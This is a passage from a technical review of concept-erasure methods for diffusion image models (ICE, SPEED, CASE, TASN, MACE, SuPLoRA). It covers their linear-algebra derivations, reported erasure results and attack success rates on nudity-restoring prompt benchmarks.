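A smaller experiment shows what the weighting contributes. Das Biswas and colleagues erased "cat" at several strengths and tested the result on 100 images of ten concepts, mostly other animals such as tigers and dogs.

| Strength β | "Cat" and "feline" still recognised (%) | Other concepts recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 96 |
| 2 | 8 | 94 |
| 5 | 6 | 86 |
| 100 | 0 | 86 |
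| No limit | 0 | 52 |

The full projection removed cats but also nearly halved recognition of everything else. So the directions with small shares, which it removes along with the main one, matter a good deal for other animals. Weighting by singular value protects those animals without anyone having to list them.

### Concepts that overlap with the target

When weighting is not enough, the term P_f P_r restores what the target shares with retained concepts. This weakens the erasure, especially when the target closely resembles a retained concept. For example, let the target be (1, 0) and a retained concept be (0.6, 0.8), with full projections for both. Removing the target alone turns the retained concept into (0, 0.8). Adding the term keeps the retained concept at (0.6, 0.8), but the target becomes (0.36, 0) instead of zero.

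Das Biswas, Roy and Roy (2025), in *Now You See It, Now You Don’t*, proposed Instant Concept Erasure (ICE), which treats overlap differently. It builds a weighted operator P_e for the target and another, P_p, for what should be preserved. By default, it computes P_p from the embedding of an empty prompt, which stands for the model's general knowledge, so the user doesn't have to list what to preserve. The weights are 2τᵢ/(τᵢ + τ_max), where τ_max is the largest singular value. In the example with shares of 80%, 15% and 5%, the weights are 1, 0.60 and 0.40, so ICE erases more strongly than CURE does at either of its usual settings.

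ICE then computes an operator for the directions that the two subspaces have in common:

P_∩ = 2P_e(P_e + P_p)†P_p

The symbol † denotes the pseudoinverse, which inverts a matrix on the directions it doesn't send to zero. To decide what to subtract from an embedding x, ICE looks for the vector y that minimises

‖y − P_e x‖² + ‖P_∩ y‖²

The first term keeps y close to the target's part of x, and the second penalises any part of y in the overlap. The solution gives the edit

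W′ = W[I − (I + P_∩²)⁻¹P_e]

If a direction belongs to both subspaces, ICE removes half of it, because the two terms act on it with equal strength. CURE would leave such a direction unchanged. If the subspaces lie at an angle and meet only at the origin, as the two lines do in the example, P_∩ is zero and ICE does not protect the retained concept. "Overlap" in this formula therefore covers only directions that lie in both subspaces, which is much narrower than similarity. Prompts can still share a direction exactly, since CLIP's encoder gives the start token the same embedding in every prompt.

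The published results don't show how much this treatment of overlap contributes. ICE's success rates were within two percentage points of CURE's on all five sets of prompts that try to bring back nudity. Its FID on COCO captions was 21.94, much better than UCE's 31.25, but the table has no value for CURE. ICE's clearer advance is that it also edits text-to-video models. In those with a transformer backbone, it changes the layer that first processes the text embeddings.

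### Directions that retained concepts don't use

*SPEED* gives protection priority over erasure. It allows only changes to W that have no effect on the listed retained concepts. The directions perpendicular to all their embeddings form what linear algebra calls a null space. *SPEED* finds it by decomposing the matrix Σⱼ rⱼrⱼᵀ and keeping the directions with a singular value of zero. Let P₀ be the projection onto these directions. The edited matrix has the form

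W′ = W + ΔP₀

Since P₀rⱼ = 0 for every retained embedding, W′rⱼ equals Wrⱼ for any Δ. The method therefore selects the Δ that best turns each target into its replacement, with a penalty on large changes.

In the two-dimensional example, with a replacement of zero and a negligible penalty, this combines the advantages of both results for the listed concepts. The table shows what each edit does to an embedding before it reaches W. The third concept, (0, 1), is not listed.

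| Edit | Target (1, 0) | Retained (0.6, 0.8) | Unlisted (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection without retained concepts | (0, 0) | (0, 0.8) | (0, 1) |
| ICE | (0, 0) | (0, 0.8) | (0, 1) |
| CURE's operator with full projections | (0.36, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.48, 1) |
| Null-space edit | (0, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.75, 1) |

This alters the unlisted concept more. Removing a target c of length 1 within the null space requires a change of size ‖Wc‖/‖P₀c‖. Here ‖P₀c‖ is 0.8, so the change is a quarter larger than in a plain projection. If only a tenth of the target's length lay in the null space, the change would be ten times as large as in a plain projection and would noticeably affect other concepts. The penalty on Δ limits this effect but leaves more of the target in place.

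A long list of retained concepts causes another problem. The null space has 768 dimensions minus the number of independent retained embeddings, so it shrinks as the list grows and can disappear. Earlier null-space methods responded by also including directions with small singular values, but then the retained concepts are no longer fully protected. *SPEED* changes the list instead, in three ways:

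- It computes the edit once without any protection, measures how far the output for each retained concept moves, and keeps only the concepts that move more than average.
- It adds variations of the remaining concepts. To make them, it adds random noise along the directions with the smallest singular values of W, so that each variation looks almost the same to the layer as the original concept.
- It requires the outputs for the start token and the empty prompt to stay exactly the same, since every generation uses them.

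When the researchers erased Van Gogh, the average FID for images of four other painters was 50.43 with the plain null-space method. Protecting the start token and the empty prompt lowered it to 48.17, filtering the list lowered it to 38.02, and adding the variations lowered it to 29.35. The images for Van Gogh prompts also matched their prompts less well, so the better protection did not come from weaker erasure.

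The gain is largest when there are many targets. *SPEED* erased 100 celebrities from a model in five seconds, then used a face recogniser to test the model on those celebrities and 100 others.

| Method | Erased celebrities recognised (%) | Other celebrities recognised (%) | FID on COCO captions | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 90.18 | 89.66 | – | – |
| UCE | 0.00 | 20.92 | 185.46 | 2.1 |
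| RECE | 2.43 | 23.71 | 177.57 | 11.0 |
| MACE | 4.80 | 80.20 | 50.41 | 1,736 |
| *SPEED* | 5.87 | 85.54 | 44.97 | 5.0 |

UCE's perfect score on the erased celebrities means little, because its FID shows that it also badly degraded ordinary images. Its result also depends heavily on the test setup. In the similar test in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, UCE erased too little. *SPEED* did well in both tests.

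The paper also claims to prove that UCE always changes the outputs for retained concepts by at least some positive amount, but the proof doesn't account for singular values of zero. If all the retained embeddings are perpendicular to all the targets, UCE doesn't change their outputs at all. Embeddings of real prompts are rarely perpendicular, though, so in practice UCE usually does change the outputs for retained concepts.

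*HOSE* (2026) takes a similar approach. It restricts its changes to directions perpendicular to features of general knowledge and limits the size of the change separately for each layer.

### From text embeddings to activations

All these methods represent a concept by the text embeddings of a few short prompts. If a user describes Pikachu in a long sentence that resembles none of them, the edit may fail to block the concept. Moon, Jun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models*. They took six short prompts for each concept, such as "a photo of Pikachu", and computed one set of directions from the text embeddings and another from the activations, meaning the outputs of the cross-attention layers while the model generates images.

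Moon and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on each set to separate the six prompts from similar prompts for other concepts, and tested both classifiers on new, more natural prompts for the target. The classifier trained on text directions recognised 12.0% of the new prompts, while the one trained on activations recognised 64.3% with only six vectors, the same number as for the text. Using 600 activation vectors raised this only to 65.8%, so the advantage doesn't come from having more data.

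The experiment supports the objection, but Moon and colleagues report only how many target prompts each classifier found, so a classifier that also flagged many harmless prompts would score well. Comparing actual erasures gives better evidence. Averaged over categories, the target appeared in 13.9% of images after erasure with activation directions and in 39.2% after erasure with text directions. Retained concepts survived about equally well, at 60.6% and 61.3% respectively.

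Their eraser, Cross-Attention Subspace Erasure (CASE), runs each prompt from ten random starting points for ten denoising steps. At each layer, it averages the activations over the image and collects the results, which makes 600 vectors for six prompts. It decomposes them and keeps enough directions to cover 95% of their variance. Retained concepts go through the same procedure. With P_f and P_r as full projections onto the two subspaces, the edit is

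W′ = [I − P_f(I − P_r)]W

The bracketed term has the same form as CURE's operator, but it multiplies W from the left, so it removes directions from the layer's output rather than from the text embedding. Spectral Nullification also acts on the output side, using the output directions of each head's own OV matrix. CASE instead computes its directions from the layer's outputs for the concept, and each layer gets its own operator.

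When Moon and colleagues recorded from one denoising step instead of ten, the target still appeared in 74.1% of images. With one random starting point instead of ten, erasure was stronger, with the target appearing in 8.8% of images, but retention fell to 53.1%, probably because some of the directions were specific to one image rather than to the concept.

CASE applies the same operator to the key matrix as to the value matrix, without a clear justification. Activations are mixtures of values, and keys have separate coordinates, so a direction that represents Pikachu in the values has no particular meaning in the keys. The paper's experiments don't test editing the value matrix alone.

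Better prompts also help the text-based edit. When Moon and colleagues replaced the six templates for Pikachu with natural prompts, both the text-based and activation-based versions erased more. Adding more natural prompts strengthened the text-based erasure but damaged other characters, while the activation-based version stayed effective and retained more of the other concepts. The objection about short prompts is therefore partly about the prompts and partly about what text embeddings can represent.

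The table gives results on Stable Diffusion 1.5 for ten targets, each erased separately. Each cell shows how often a detector found the target, followed by the score for retained concepts, both in per cent. For nudity, the second number measures how well the model preserves concepts with nearby text embeddings.

| Target | Unedited model | UCE | CURE | CASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artistic styles | 65.5 / 63.6 | 37.2 / 14.0 | 42.7 / 58.7 | 20.7 / 60.1 |
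| Characters | 85.5 / 66.3 | 1.1 / 48.2 | 46.3 / 58.3 | 7.7 / 59.8 |
| Celebrities | 68.5 / 62.1 | 0.2 / 47.4 | 48.2 / 58.9 | 10.2 / 60.7 |
| Nudity | 37.7 / 60.9 | 19.6 / 57.1 | 26.3 / 57.4 | 1.6 / 40.2 |

CASE erased characters and celebrities less completely than UCE, but did much less damage to similar ones. CURE did far worse here than in its own paper, where Das Biswas and colleagues reported that Ring-A-Bell prompts brought back nudity 1.3% of the time. Moon and colleagues measured 59.2%. The unedited model's rates in the two tests were fairly close, at 83.1% and 73.1%, so harder prompts can't explain the gap. It might come from differences in how each group ran CURE or chose its prompts for the concept. CURE's resistance to such attacks will remain uncertain until someone independently reproduces either figure.

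CASE depends more on its retained concepts than CURE is claimed to. Without retained concepts, CASE removed Pikachu almost completely but also badly damaged other characters. Moon and colleagues used no retained prompts for nudity because they saw no natural set of neighbouring concepts. Nudity is the only category in which CASE preserved other concepts less well than UCE and CURE.

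## Varying the edit over the denoising steps

Spectral Nullification zeroes the same components at every denoising step, although the attention weights and each component's contribution to the image change from step to step. Timestep-Adaptive Spectral Nullification (TASN), from Bandara and colleagues, edits most strongly at the steps where the concept is most active. TASN needs no training, but it requires first measuring when each concept is active.

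### Concept energy

Bandara and colleagues run the model on pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "A photo of a woman" and "A photo of a nude woman". At each step t, they record what a cross-attention layer adds to the image features for each prompt, average it over all image positions, and take the difference, d(t). The activity of component i in head h is the extent of d(t) along that component's output direction:

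δᵢ⁽ʰ⁾(t) = |uᵢ⁽ʰ⁾ᵀ d(t)|

They average this over the prompt pairs and combine all components into the concept energy

E(t) = √( Σₕ Σᵢ δᵢ⁽ʰ⁾(t)² )

They measured E(t) for their 36 concepts, using six prompt pairs per concept and 30 denoising steps. The table shows the step by which half of the energy has passed, the step by which 90% has passed, and the average step weighted by energy.

| Category | Stable Diffusion 1.4: 50% / 90% / average | SDXL: 50% / 90% / average |
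|---|---|---|
| Content | 4.2 / 13.6 / 7.4 | 5.2 / 14.9 / 8.0 |
| Objects | 6.3 / 18.1 / 9.6 | 7.2 / 19.6 / 10.1 |
| Styles | 8.7 / 22.4 / 12.4 | 9.9 / 23.2 / 12.9 |

On average, content fades first and styles last in both models, but not every concept follows this order. The standard error of 0.6 steps over the 12 content concepts implies a standard deviation of about two steps, roughly the gap between the averages for content and objects.

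The energy is also concentrated in a few heads, with five of the 128 accounting for about a fifth of it. For content and objects, these heads are mostly in the U-Net's middle block. Styles also depend on heads in the later blocks, which restore the resolution.

Bandara and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that cross-attention becomes less active over time whatever the concept. They tracked how well words such as "nude" align with the active components, subtracting the alignment of unrelated words such as "algorithm". The difference starts high and falls towards zero. But a general decline would produce the same curve, because their formula multiplies each word's fixed alignment by the component's activity. The different rates for the three categories are better evidence that the timing depends on the concept.

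### Other evidence on timing

In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025) found what looks like the opposite for styles. They switched prompts partway through generation, for example from a person to an old person, and checked whether the final image showed the added concept. In five models, including SDXL and FLUX, styles, weather and colours had to be added early. Age and gender could be added around the middle, and accessories later still. The timing also depended on the scene. In SDXL, a baby could be added later at a playground than at a bus stop.

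In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) changed internal features of Stable Diffusion 1.4 directly. Changes in the early steps affected the layout but couldn't impose a style. Changes in the middle steps altered the style without affecting the layout, and changes in the last fifth of the process affected only minor textures.

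These results are compatible, because concept energy measures how strongly the layers' outputs still express a concept, not whether the concept can still change the picture. A layer may keep adding brushstrokes after the image has settled into a style. The most relevant experiment for erasure would be to switch from a prompt with the concept to one without it. Sammani and colleagues tried this too, but found the results less stable and harder to interpret.

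Some methods that train an eraser also select particular denoising steps. Mola and Pereira switch prompts during generation to find the steps at which the original and replacement concepts diverge, and train only on those. *SDErasure*, by Miao, Fang and colleagues, selects the critical steps with a classifier built from the diffusion model.

### The least harmful schedule

Let m(t) = 1 − α(t) be the share of a component's strength that the edit removes at step t, so that m = 1 zeroes it. Bandara and colleagues start with the pool of components that Spectral Nullification would zero, the top 20%. They divide what the pool writes at each step into a part along the directions active for the concept, with length a(t), and a remainder of length g(t). They then look for the schedule that minimises

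Σₜ m(t)² g(t)² subject to Σₜ m(t) a(t) ≥ R

where the first sum is the collateral cost and R is the required amount of removal.

Raising m(t) slightly adds cost at the rate 2m(t)g(t)² and removal at the rate a(t). At the best schedule, the ratio of these two rates must be the same at every step. Otherwise, one could lower the cost by moving some of the removal to a cheaper step. Calling the common ratio λ gives

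m(t) = λa(t) / (2g(t)²)

and choosing λ to meet the requirement exactly gives

m(t) = R · [a(t)/g(t)²] / Σₛ [a(s)²/g(s)²]

If g is the same at every step, which Bandara and colleagues call stable interference, it cancels:

m(t) = R a(t) / Σₛ a(s)²

The edit should then be proportional to how much of the concept is present. For example, a could be 4, 2 and 1 over three steps, with g = 1 throughout.

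| Schedule | m at the three steps | Concept removed | Collateral cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing at every step | 1, 1, 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Equal partial strength | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 5.25 | 1.69 |
| Proportional | 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 5.25 | 1.31 |

Which step should get the strongest edit depends on the assumption about g. If g were 2 at the first step, a/g² would be 1, 2 and 1 over the three steps, and the strongest edit should be at the second step, even though only half as much of the concept is present there as at the first.

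### The schedule in practice

TASN uses the measured energy in place of a(t):

α(t) = 1 − (1 − α_min) (E(t) / E_max)^γ

E_max is the energy at the peak step, α_min is the scaling factor at that step, and γ controls how sharply the edit concentrates around the peak. The defaults are α_min = 0 and γ = 1.

If the energy at some step is half its peak, the default settings give α = 0.5. In the two-by-two matrix with singular values 10 and 5, this lowers the second singular value to 2.5, so the output for the concept prompt changes from (22, 10.5) to (22, 5.25). With γ = 2, α would be 0.75 and the second number in the output would be 7.9. With γ = 0.5, α would be 0.29 and the second number would be 3.1.

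TASN also changes which components it edits. At each step, it edits only those in the pool whose activity is at least a tenth of the pool's highest. This set shrinks quickly for content and objects, while for styles it starts smaller but shrinks more slowly.

An edit that changes at every step can't be saved in the output matrix, so it needs extra code during generation, which a user with the weights can leave out. TASN also applies its schedule to harmless prompts unless a separate gate turns it off. By contrast, *Inference Time Concept Removal Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* describes a method that estimates at each step how strongly the unwanted concept is present in the current image and adjusts its correction to match.

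### Problems with the derivation

The derivation leaves out the condition that α can't be negative. In the three-step example, requiring R = 6 gives m = 1.14 at the first step, which would reverse the component instead of removing it. With the limit m ≤ 1, the best schedule is 1, 0.8 and 0.4, which is no longer proportional. As R approaches 7, the best schedule approaches zeroing at every step. The practical formula avoids negative values by dividing by the peak, but the user can no longer choose R. With the default settings and stable interference, R is always Σa²/a_max, or 5.25 in the example.

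The derivation also treats all output directions as perpendicular. This is true within one head, but directions from different heads in a layer can overlap because the heads write to the same space. If two heads have output directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the difference between the prompts is (1, 0), the activities are 1 and 0.6. The energy is then 1.17, although the difference has length 1. The overlap also means that editing the active components changes part of the remainder, which the derivation treats as separate. And because d(t) combines the output of all heads in the layer, the measurement can attribute one head's output to another.

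To support their claim that interference is stable, Bandara and colleagues report the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. Across steps, it averages 9.4% for g² and 67.1% for E. This contrast is convincing evidence of stability, especially since squaring a quantity generally increases its relative variation. But the practical schedule also needs g to be small, and the coefficient of variation doesn't measure size. Bandara and colleagues assume that E² = a² + g², so if a fell from 4 to 1 while g stayed at 3, E would fall only from 5 to 3.16. The edit would then drop to 63% of its peak strength, when it should drop to 25%.

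In the paper's measurements, the energy E falls to a small fraction of its peak, which would rule out such a large g if the equation held. However, E comes from the difference between two prompts, which cancels what they have in common. The collateral cost is supposed to represent general visual information, much of which the prompts share, so a small E doesn't show that the edit does little harm to ordinary pictures.

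The two parts of TASN also fit together poorly in theory. Bandara and colleagues state that editing only the active components leaves the remainder g unchanged. The collateral cost they minimise would then be zero at any strength, so the best choice would be to zero the active components at every step. Varying the strength as well can help only if the active components also carry useful information, which the collateral cost doesn't measure.

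### Removal and image quality

The table shows attack success rates for nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Method | I2P | MMA | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell K16 | Ring-A-Bell K38 | Ring-A-Bell K77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Nullification | 4.24 | 17.60 | 18.54 | 8.45 | 41.05 | 35.79 | 30.53 |
| TASN | 2.29 | 12.23 | 10.93 | 6.94 | 30.21 | 10.14 | 20.96 |
| SLD-Strong | 2.33 | 7.70 | 11.71 | 7.04 | 18.95 | 10.53 | 6.32 |
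| RECE | 4.24 | 25.00 | 21.46 | 9.15 | 10.53 | 9.47 | 7.37 |
| SDErasure | 7.52 | 16.77 | 17.68 | 13.88 | 66.24 | 68.01 | 77.30 |

TASN outperformed uniform nullification on every prompt set. It also recovered about four fifths of the CLIP score that uniform nullification had lost. SLD-Strong and RECE removed more nudity on some sets, but their CLIP scores were among the lowest.

TASN's narrow wins over SLD-Strong, such as 6.94% against 7.04%, mean nothing because the two methods' rates must come from different numbers of images. The older methods' rates, which match those of Bae and colleagues, all correspond to whole numbers of prompts, such as 39 out of 95 for Spectral Nullification on Ring-A-Bell K16. None of TASN's seven rates does, perhaps because they were computed from several images per prompt.

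On P4D, Bandara and colleagues tested the role of timing by applying uniform nullification at only some of the denoising steps. They also tested each part of TASN separately.

| Edit | Attack success rate on P4D (%) | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.76 | 31.54 |
| Uniform, steps 0–5 only | 37.85 | 31.47 |
| Uniform, steps 5–10 only | 57.64 | 31.41 |
| Uniform, steps 10–20 only | 63.18 | 31.24 |
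| Uniform, steps 20–30 only | 67.43 | 31.12 |
| Uniform, all steps | 18.54 | 30.64 |
| Uniform, all steps, 8% of components | 43.27 | 31.16 |
| Adaptive strength only | 12.76 | 31.25 |
| Adaptive components only | 11.71 | 31.19 |
| TASN, γ = 0.5 | 9.88 | 31.07 |
| TASN, γ = 1 | 10.93 | 31.37 |
| TASN, γ = 2 | 11.14 | 31.42 |

The best evidence for the method comes from editing only some of the denoising steps. Editing only the first five achieved 62% of the reduction in nudity that editing all thirty did, with 8% of the loss in CLIP score. Editing only the last ten removed almost no nudity, yet lowered the CLIP score nearly half as much as editing all thirty.

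They are also evidence against stable interference, if CLIP score is a fair measure of collateral damage, because the loss per edited step was three times as large in the last window as in the first. The general solution would then concentrate the edit even more on early steps than the proportional schedule does, which is consistent with the slightly higher CLIP score at γ = 2.

Late edits do a surprising amount of damage, given that *Faster Diffusion via Temporal Attention Decomposition* (2024) reports that ignoring cross-attention after the first 10 of 25 steps made no difference to the final image in Stable Diffusion 2.1. The damage may occur because zeroing components also removes what they add for every prompt, such as their response to the start token, and later layers may rely on this.

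The improvement in removal is harder to explain. TASN never edits a component more strongly than uniform nullification does, and under its own model, zeroing everything at every step removes the most. Restricting the edit to a single window of steps lowered the attack rate for each window, so these results don't suggest that late edits bring nudity back. Bandara and colleagues don't explain how a weaker edit would remove more.

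An edit's budget is the number of components edited at each step, weighted by strength and added over all steps. Uniform nullification with 8% of components has a budget of 19,650, close to TASN's 19,068, but its attack rate is four times as high, so not every edit this weak works as well. The TASN paper attributes the difference to timing. But the uniform edit also leaves out more than half the pool, so the two edits differ in which components they change as well as when. Keeping TASN's components and shuffling its strengths across the steps would isolate the effect of timing.

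The differences between versions of TASN are too small to rank them. As γ approaches zero, the strength approaches 1 at every step, so TASN becomes the version with adaptive components only. The CLIP score falls from 31.42 to 31.07 as γ goes from 2 to 0.5, but rises to 31.19 for the adaptive-only version. This could easily be random variation, and Bandara and colleagues give no error bars for these scores.

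On the 36 concepts, a classifier still detected the target in 25.6% of TASN's images for content, 36.7% for objects and 41.2% for styles. These rates are 8 to 14 percentage points lower than with uniform nullification. TASN also had the higher CLIP score in each category. It removed the target more often than SLD-Strong for content and styles, but slightly less often for objects.

These quality results are all CLIP scores, which can miss changes in colour or detail. Bandara and colleagues don't report an FID for TASN. On SDXL, they measured when concepts appear but didn't test erasure. They describe this timing as a property of the concept rather than the architecture, but SDXL also has a U-Net with cross-attention layers. Sammani and colleagues found that concepts appear earlier in FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5, so a schedule for those models would need separate measurements.

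## Combining edits for several concepts

A company that releases a model may want to remove dozens of artists or public figures from it at once. Singular-value edits look easy to combine because they all keep the singular vectors of the original weights. Each edit multiplies the singular values by its own list of factors, so the edits commute, meaning their order does not affect the result.

The order of projections generally matters. Suppose we project out a = (1, 0) first and b = (0.6, 0.8) second, which gives the matrix W(I − aaᵀ)(I − bbᵀ). The projection on the right acts on an input first, so it turns a into (0.64, −0.48), and the other projection then leaves (0, −0.48). The second erasure has therefore restored part of the response to the first target. In the opposite order, part of the response to b would return instead. Computing a single projection for all the targets together avoids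 this. The problem doesn't arise when editing singular values, because a component multiplied by zero stays at zero whatever factors follow.

### Two edits on the same component

A drawback of sharing directions is that two edits can change the same component, and the result then depends on how the edits are combined. Suppose a singular value is 3 and two erasers each shift it by −2. Either one alone lowers it to 1. Adding both shifts gives −1, which the ReLU clips to 0, deleting the component. If each edit is instead written as a scale factor of 1/3, multiplying gives 3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/3, which keeps a ninth of the original value.

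The table compares these rules with two others, for the same singular value of 3.

| Rule | Shifts −2 and −2 | Shifts −2 and 0 | Shifts −2 and +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the shifts, then clip | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Multiply the scale factors | 1/3 | 1 | 5/3 |
| Average the shifts | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Keep the lower result | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last column matters because an erasing loss can strengthen some components while it weakens others. When edits are added, one eraser's increase can therefore cancel another's reduction. Averaging changes the model less but dilutes every eraser. With ten erasers, a shift of −2 that only one eraser makes becomes −0.2. Keeping the lower result preserves each eraser's reductions but drops the increases, which may have been protecting retained concepts.

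Shifts can be added in any order without changing the result only if the clipping comes at the end. For example, a singular value of 3 with shifts of −4 and +2 becomes 1 if it is clipped once at the end. If it is clipped after each shift, it becomes 2 when −4 is applied first and 1 when +2 is applied first. Clipping also makes an eraser harder to remove. After two shifts of −2, the stored value is 0, and adding 2 back to undo one of them gives 2 instead of the correct 1. Anyone who wants to remove erasers later has to keep the separate shifts.

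### What SVDiff found

Han and colleagues tried two of these rules on spectral shifts they had trained separately to add subjects to Stable Diffusion. They either added the shifts before clipping or took a weighted average, αδ₁ + (1 − α)δ₂. Averaging the shifts for two subjects produced intermediate subjects. Adding them kept features of both subjects but could blend their styles if the subjects were similar, whereas a sculpture and a building stayed separate.

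Han and colleagues made the same comparison with full fine-tuning, adding the complete weight changes for two subjects. This sometimes preserved the individual subjects better than adding shifts did. The building's features, for example, were clearer. They suggest that shifts interfere more because all subjects share the same directions. Their evidence is example images, but simple geometry supports the explanation. Two random changes to a matrix with 320 rows and 768 columns hardly overlap, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.002. Two random lists of 320 shifts have a typical similarity of about 0.056, which is 28 times as large.

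Han and colleagues found that the learned shifts for related subjects, such as two sculptures or two plush toys, were relatively similar. They didn't test erasure, but if the same holds there, the erasers for two painters would push many of the same components down, and adding the erasers together would push those components too far. This would probably do the most damage to the styles of other painters.

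### How signatures fill the space

Spectral Nullification has a simpler rule for combining edits. Zeroing a component twice is the same as zeroing it once, so one can zero every component that appears in at least one signature. The difficulty is the number of components this takes. If each signature contains a share p of all components and the signatures are independent, n of them together cover

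1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At 20%, two signatures cover 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the components and ten cover about 89%.

| Concepts erased | Signatures of 8% | Signatures of 15% | Signatures of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 15% | 20% |
| 2 | 15% | 28% | 36% |
| 3 | 22% | 39% | 49% |
| 5 | 34% | 56% | 67% |
| 10 | 57% | 80% | 89% |

According to Bae and colleagues, image quality can drop above the 30% level, which two signatures of 20% already exceed. Four signatures of 8% would stay within it, but a signature that small left much of the nudity in place.

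The table assumes that signatures are independent, but the overlap that Bae and colleagues measured between related concepts lowers the total. Two signatures that each contain 20% of the components, with a Jaccard similarity of J, together cover 40%/(1 + J) of them. Chance overlap gives a J of about 0.11 and the 36% in the table. To stay within 30%, J would have to be at least one third, meaning that each signature shared at least half of its components with the other. Painters with similar styles might come closer to that than unrelated concepts would. Concepts that overlapped less than chance would cover more of the components than the table shows.

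The 30% level is also only a rough guide here, because it comes from extending one concept's signature to lower-scoring components. Two signatures of 20% contain the high-scoring components of two concepts, and the damage from editing them depends on how heavily ordinary prompts use those components.

A schedule like that of Bandara and colleagues might slow the filling. Fewer components stay active late in generation, so scheduled edits for nudity and Van Gogh would compete less at that stage than permanent edits would.

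Searches of arXiv and the web found no published test of combining many singular-value erasers, whether trained shifts or signatures. The closest evidence comes from low-rank modules (LoRAs).

### MACE: one LoRA per concept

*MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is designed to erase up to 100 concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Training on one concept after another risks losing what the model learned earlier, and training on all of them together lets the concepts interfere, so *MACE* trains a separate LoRA for each concept and fuses them afterwards, in three steps.

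1. Remove traces of the target from the other words in the prompt. These traces can be enough to bring the concept back. When Lu and colleagues replaced the embedding of "puppy" with that of the final end-of-text token, the model still drew a puppy. A formula similar to UCE's changes the key and value matrices so that they treat the other words as if the prompt had named something generic, such as "sky" instead of "airplane".
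2. Train one LoRA per concept on eight generated images. A segmentation model marks the region M where the concept appears, and 50 training steps reduce the attention that the concept's tokens receive there. The loss is Σ‖A ⊙ M‖², where A is a token's attention map and ⊙ multiplies the two arrays entry by entry.
3. Fuse the LoRAs by finding the matrix W* that minimises

Σₖ Σⱼ ‖W*cₖⱼ − (W′ + ΔWₖ)cₖⱼ‖² + λ Σⱼ ‖W*rⱼ − Wrⱼ‖²

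W′ is the matrix from the first step, ΔWₖ is the LoRA for concept k, cₖⱼ are the embeddings from prompts for that concept, and rⱼ are the retained embeddings. W* has to reproduce each LoRA's effect only on that LoRA's concept. As in UCE, the solution has a closed form.

Lu and colleagues compared this with a weighted average of the LoRAs while erasing 100 celebrities. They used a face recogniser to test each version on those people and on 100 others.

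| Version | Erased celebrities recognised (%) | Other celebrities recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 96.48 | 93.88 |
| First step only | 67.79 | 85.05 |
| LoRAs averaged | 0.08 | 32.16 |
| LoRAs fused by the formula | 18.70 | 61.78 |
| Fused, with training focused on later denoising steps | 4.31 | 84.56 |

Averaging the 100 LoRAs erased the targets almost completely but damaged images of other people, which contradicts the paper's claim that averaging weakens the erasure. One possible reason is that every LoRA partly suppresses faces in general. Averaging keeps this shared effect at full strength but reduces the part specific to each person to a hundredth. Spectral shifts could behave the same way, since Han and colleagues found that they are similar for related subjects.

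*Z-Erase* (2026), a method for newer transformer-based models, is more favourable to averaging. It reports that adding LoRAs at full strength often erases too much, while a weighted average removes several concepts and leaves unrelated content intact. It supports this only with example images, which are weaker evidence than the test on 200 celebrities.

The fusion formula accounts for only part of *MACE*'s result. Changing which steps are used for training raised recognition of the other celebrities by another 23 points. Lu and colleagues argue that a portrait first forms as a general face and only later becomes a particular person, so training on the later steps can erase Bill Clinton without affecting Bill Murray.

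Lu and colleagues also used *MACE* to erase 100 artistic styles. The CLIP score for the erased artists fell from 29.63 to 22.59, while the score for 100 other artists fell only from 28.90 to 28.58. ESD-x lowered the erased artists' score further, to 20.89, but also lowered the other artists' score to 21.21. However, *MACE*'s combined score for removal and retention on celebrities declined as the number of targets rose from 10 to 100, and Lu and colleagues warn that this could prevent it from scaling to thousands.

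Lu and colleagues also tried training only the value matrices, which singular-value edits to OV matrices change too. After 50 steps, recognition of the other celebrities fell to 38.65%. After five steps it was 80.45%, about the same as after 50 steps on the keys alone. But the loss acts on attention maps, which a value matrix can influence only through later layers, so the result provides little evidence about erasers that train values with a more suitable loss.

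### Fusing spectral shifts the same way

One can apply *MACE*'s fusion objective to singular values. The following rule is a derivation, not a published method. Let sᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ be the value that eraser k gives to component i, aᵢₖ² the total squared projection of concept k's embeddings onto the input direction vᵢ, and ρᵢ the same total for retained embeddings. If W* has to keep the original singular vectors, the objective separates into one small problem per component, with the solution

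sᵢ = (Σₖ aᵢₖ² sᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ + λρᵢσᵢ) / (Σₖ aᵢₖ² + λρᵢ)

This is a weighted average, with each eraser weighted in proportion to its concept's squared projection onto the component. In the earlier example with a singular value of 3, ignoring retained concepts, if both erasers lower the value to 1, the fused value is also 1, so the shared component isn't weakened twice. If only the first eraser lowers it to 1, and the squared projections are 4 for its concept and 1 for the other, the fused value is (4 × 1 + 1 × 3)/5 = 1.4, compared with 2 for a plain average.

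The rule can't remove the conflict, though, because a singular value has to be the same for every prompt. If a hundred concepts use a component equally and only one eraser lowers it from 3 to 1, the fused value is 2.98. *MACE* and closed-form methods such as *SPEED*, which also erased 100 celebrities, can change the whole matrix, so they have much more freedom to keep the edits for different targets from interfering.

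### SuPLoRA: protecting the category

Erasing many members of a category can damage the category itself. Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* that Stable Diffusion loses its ability to draw a person as the number of erased celebrities rises from 10 to 50. Their method, SuPLoRA, groups the targets by similarity and uses a language model to name each group's category, or supertype, such as "bird" for "jay", "macaw" and "bald eagle". Each group then shares one LoRA.

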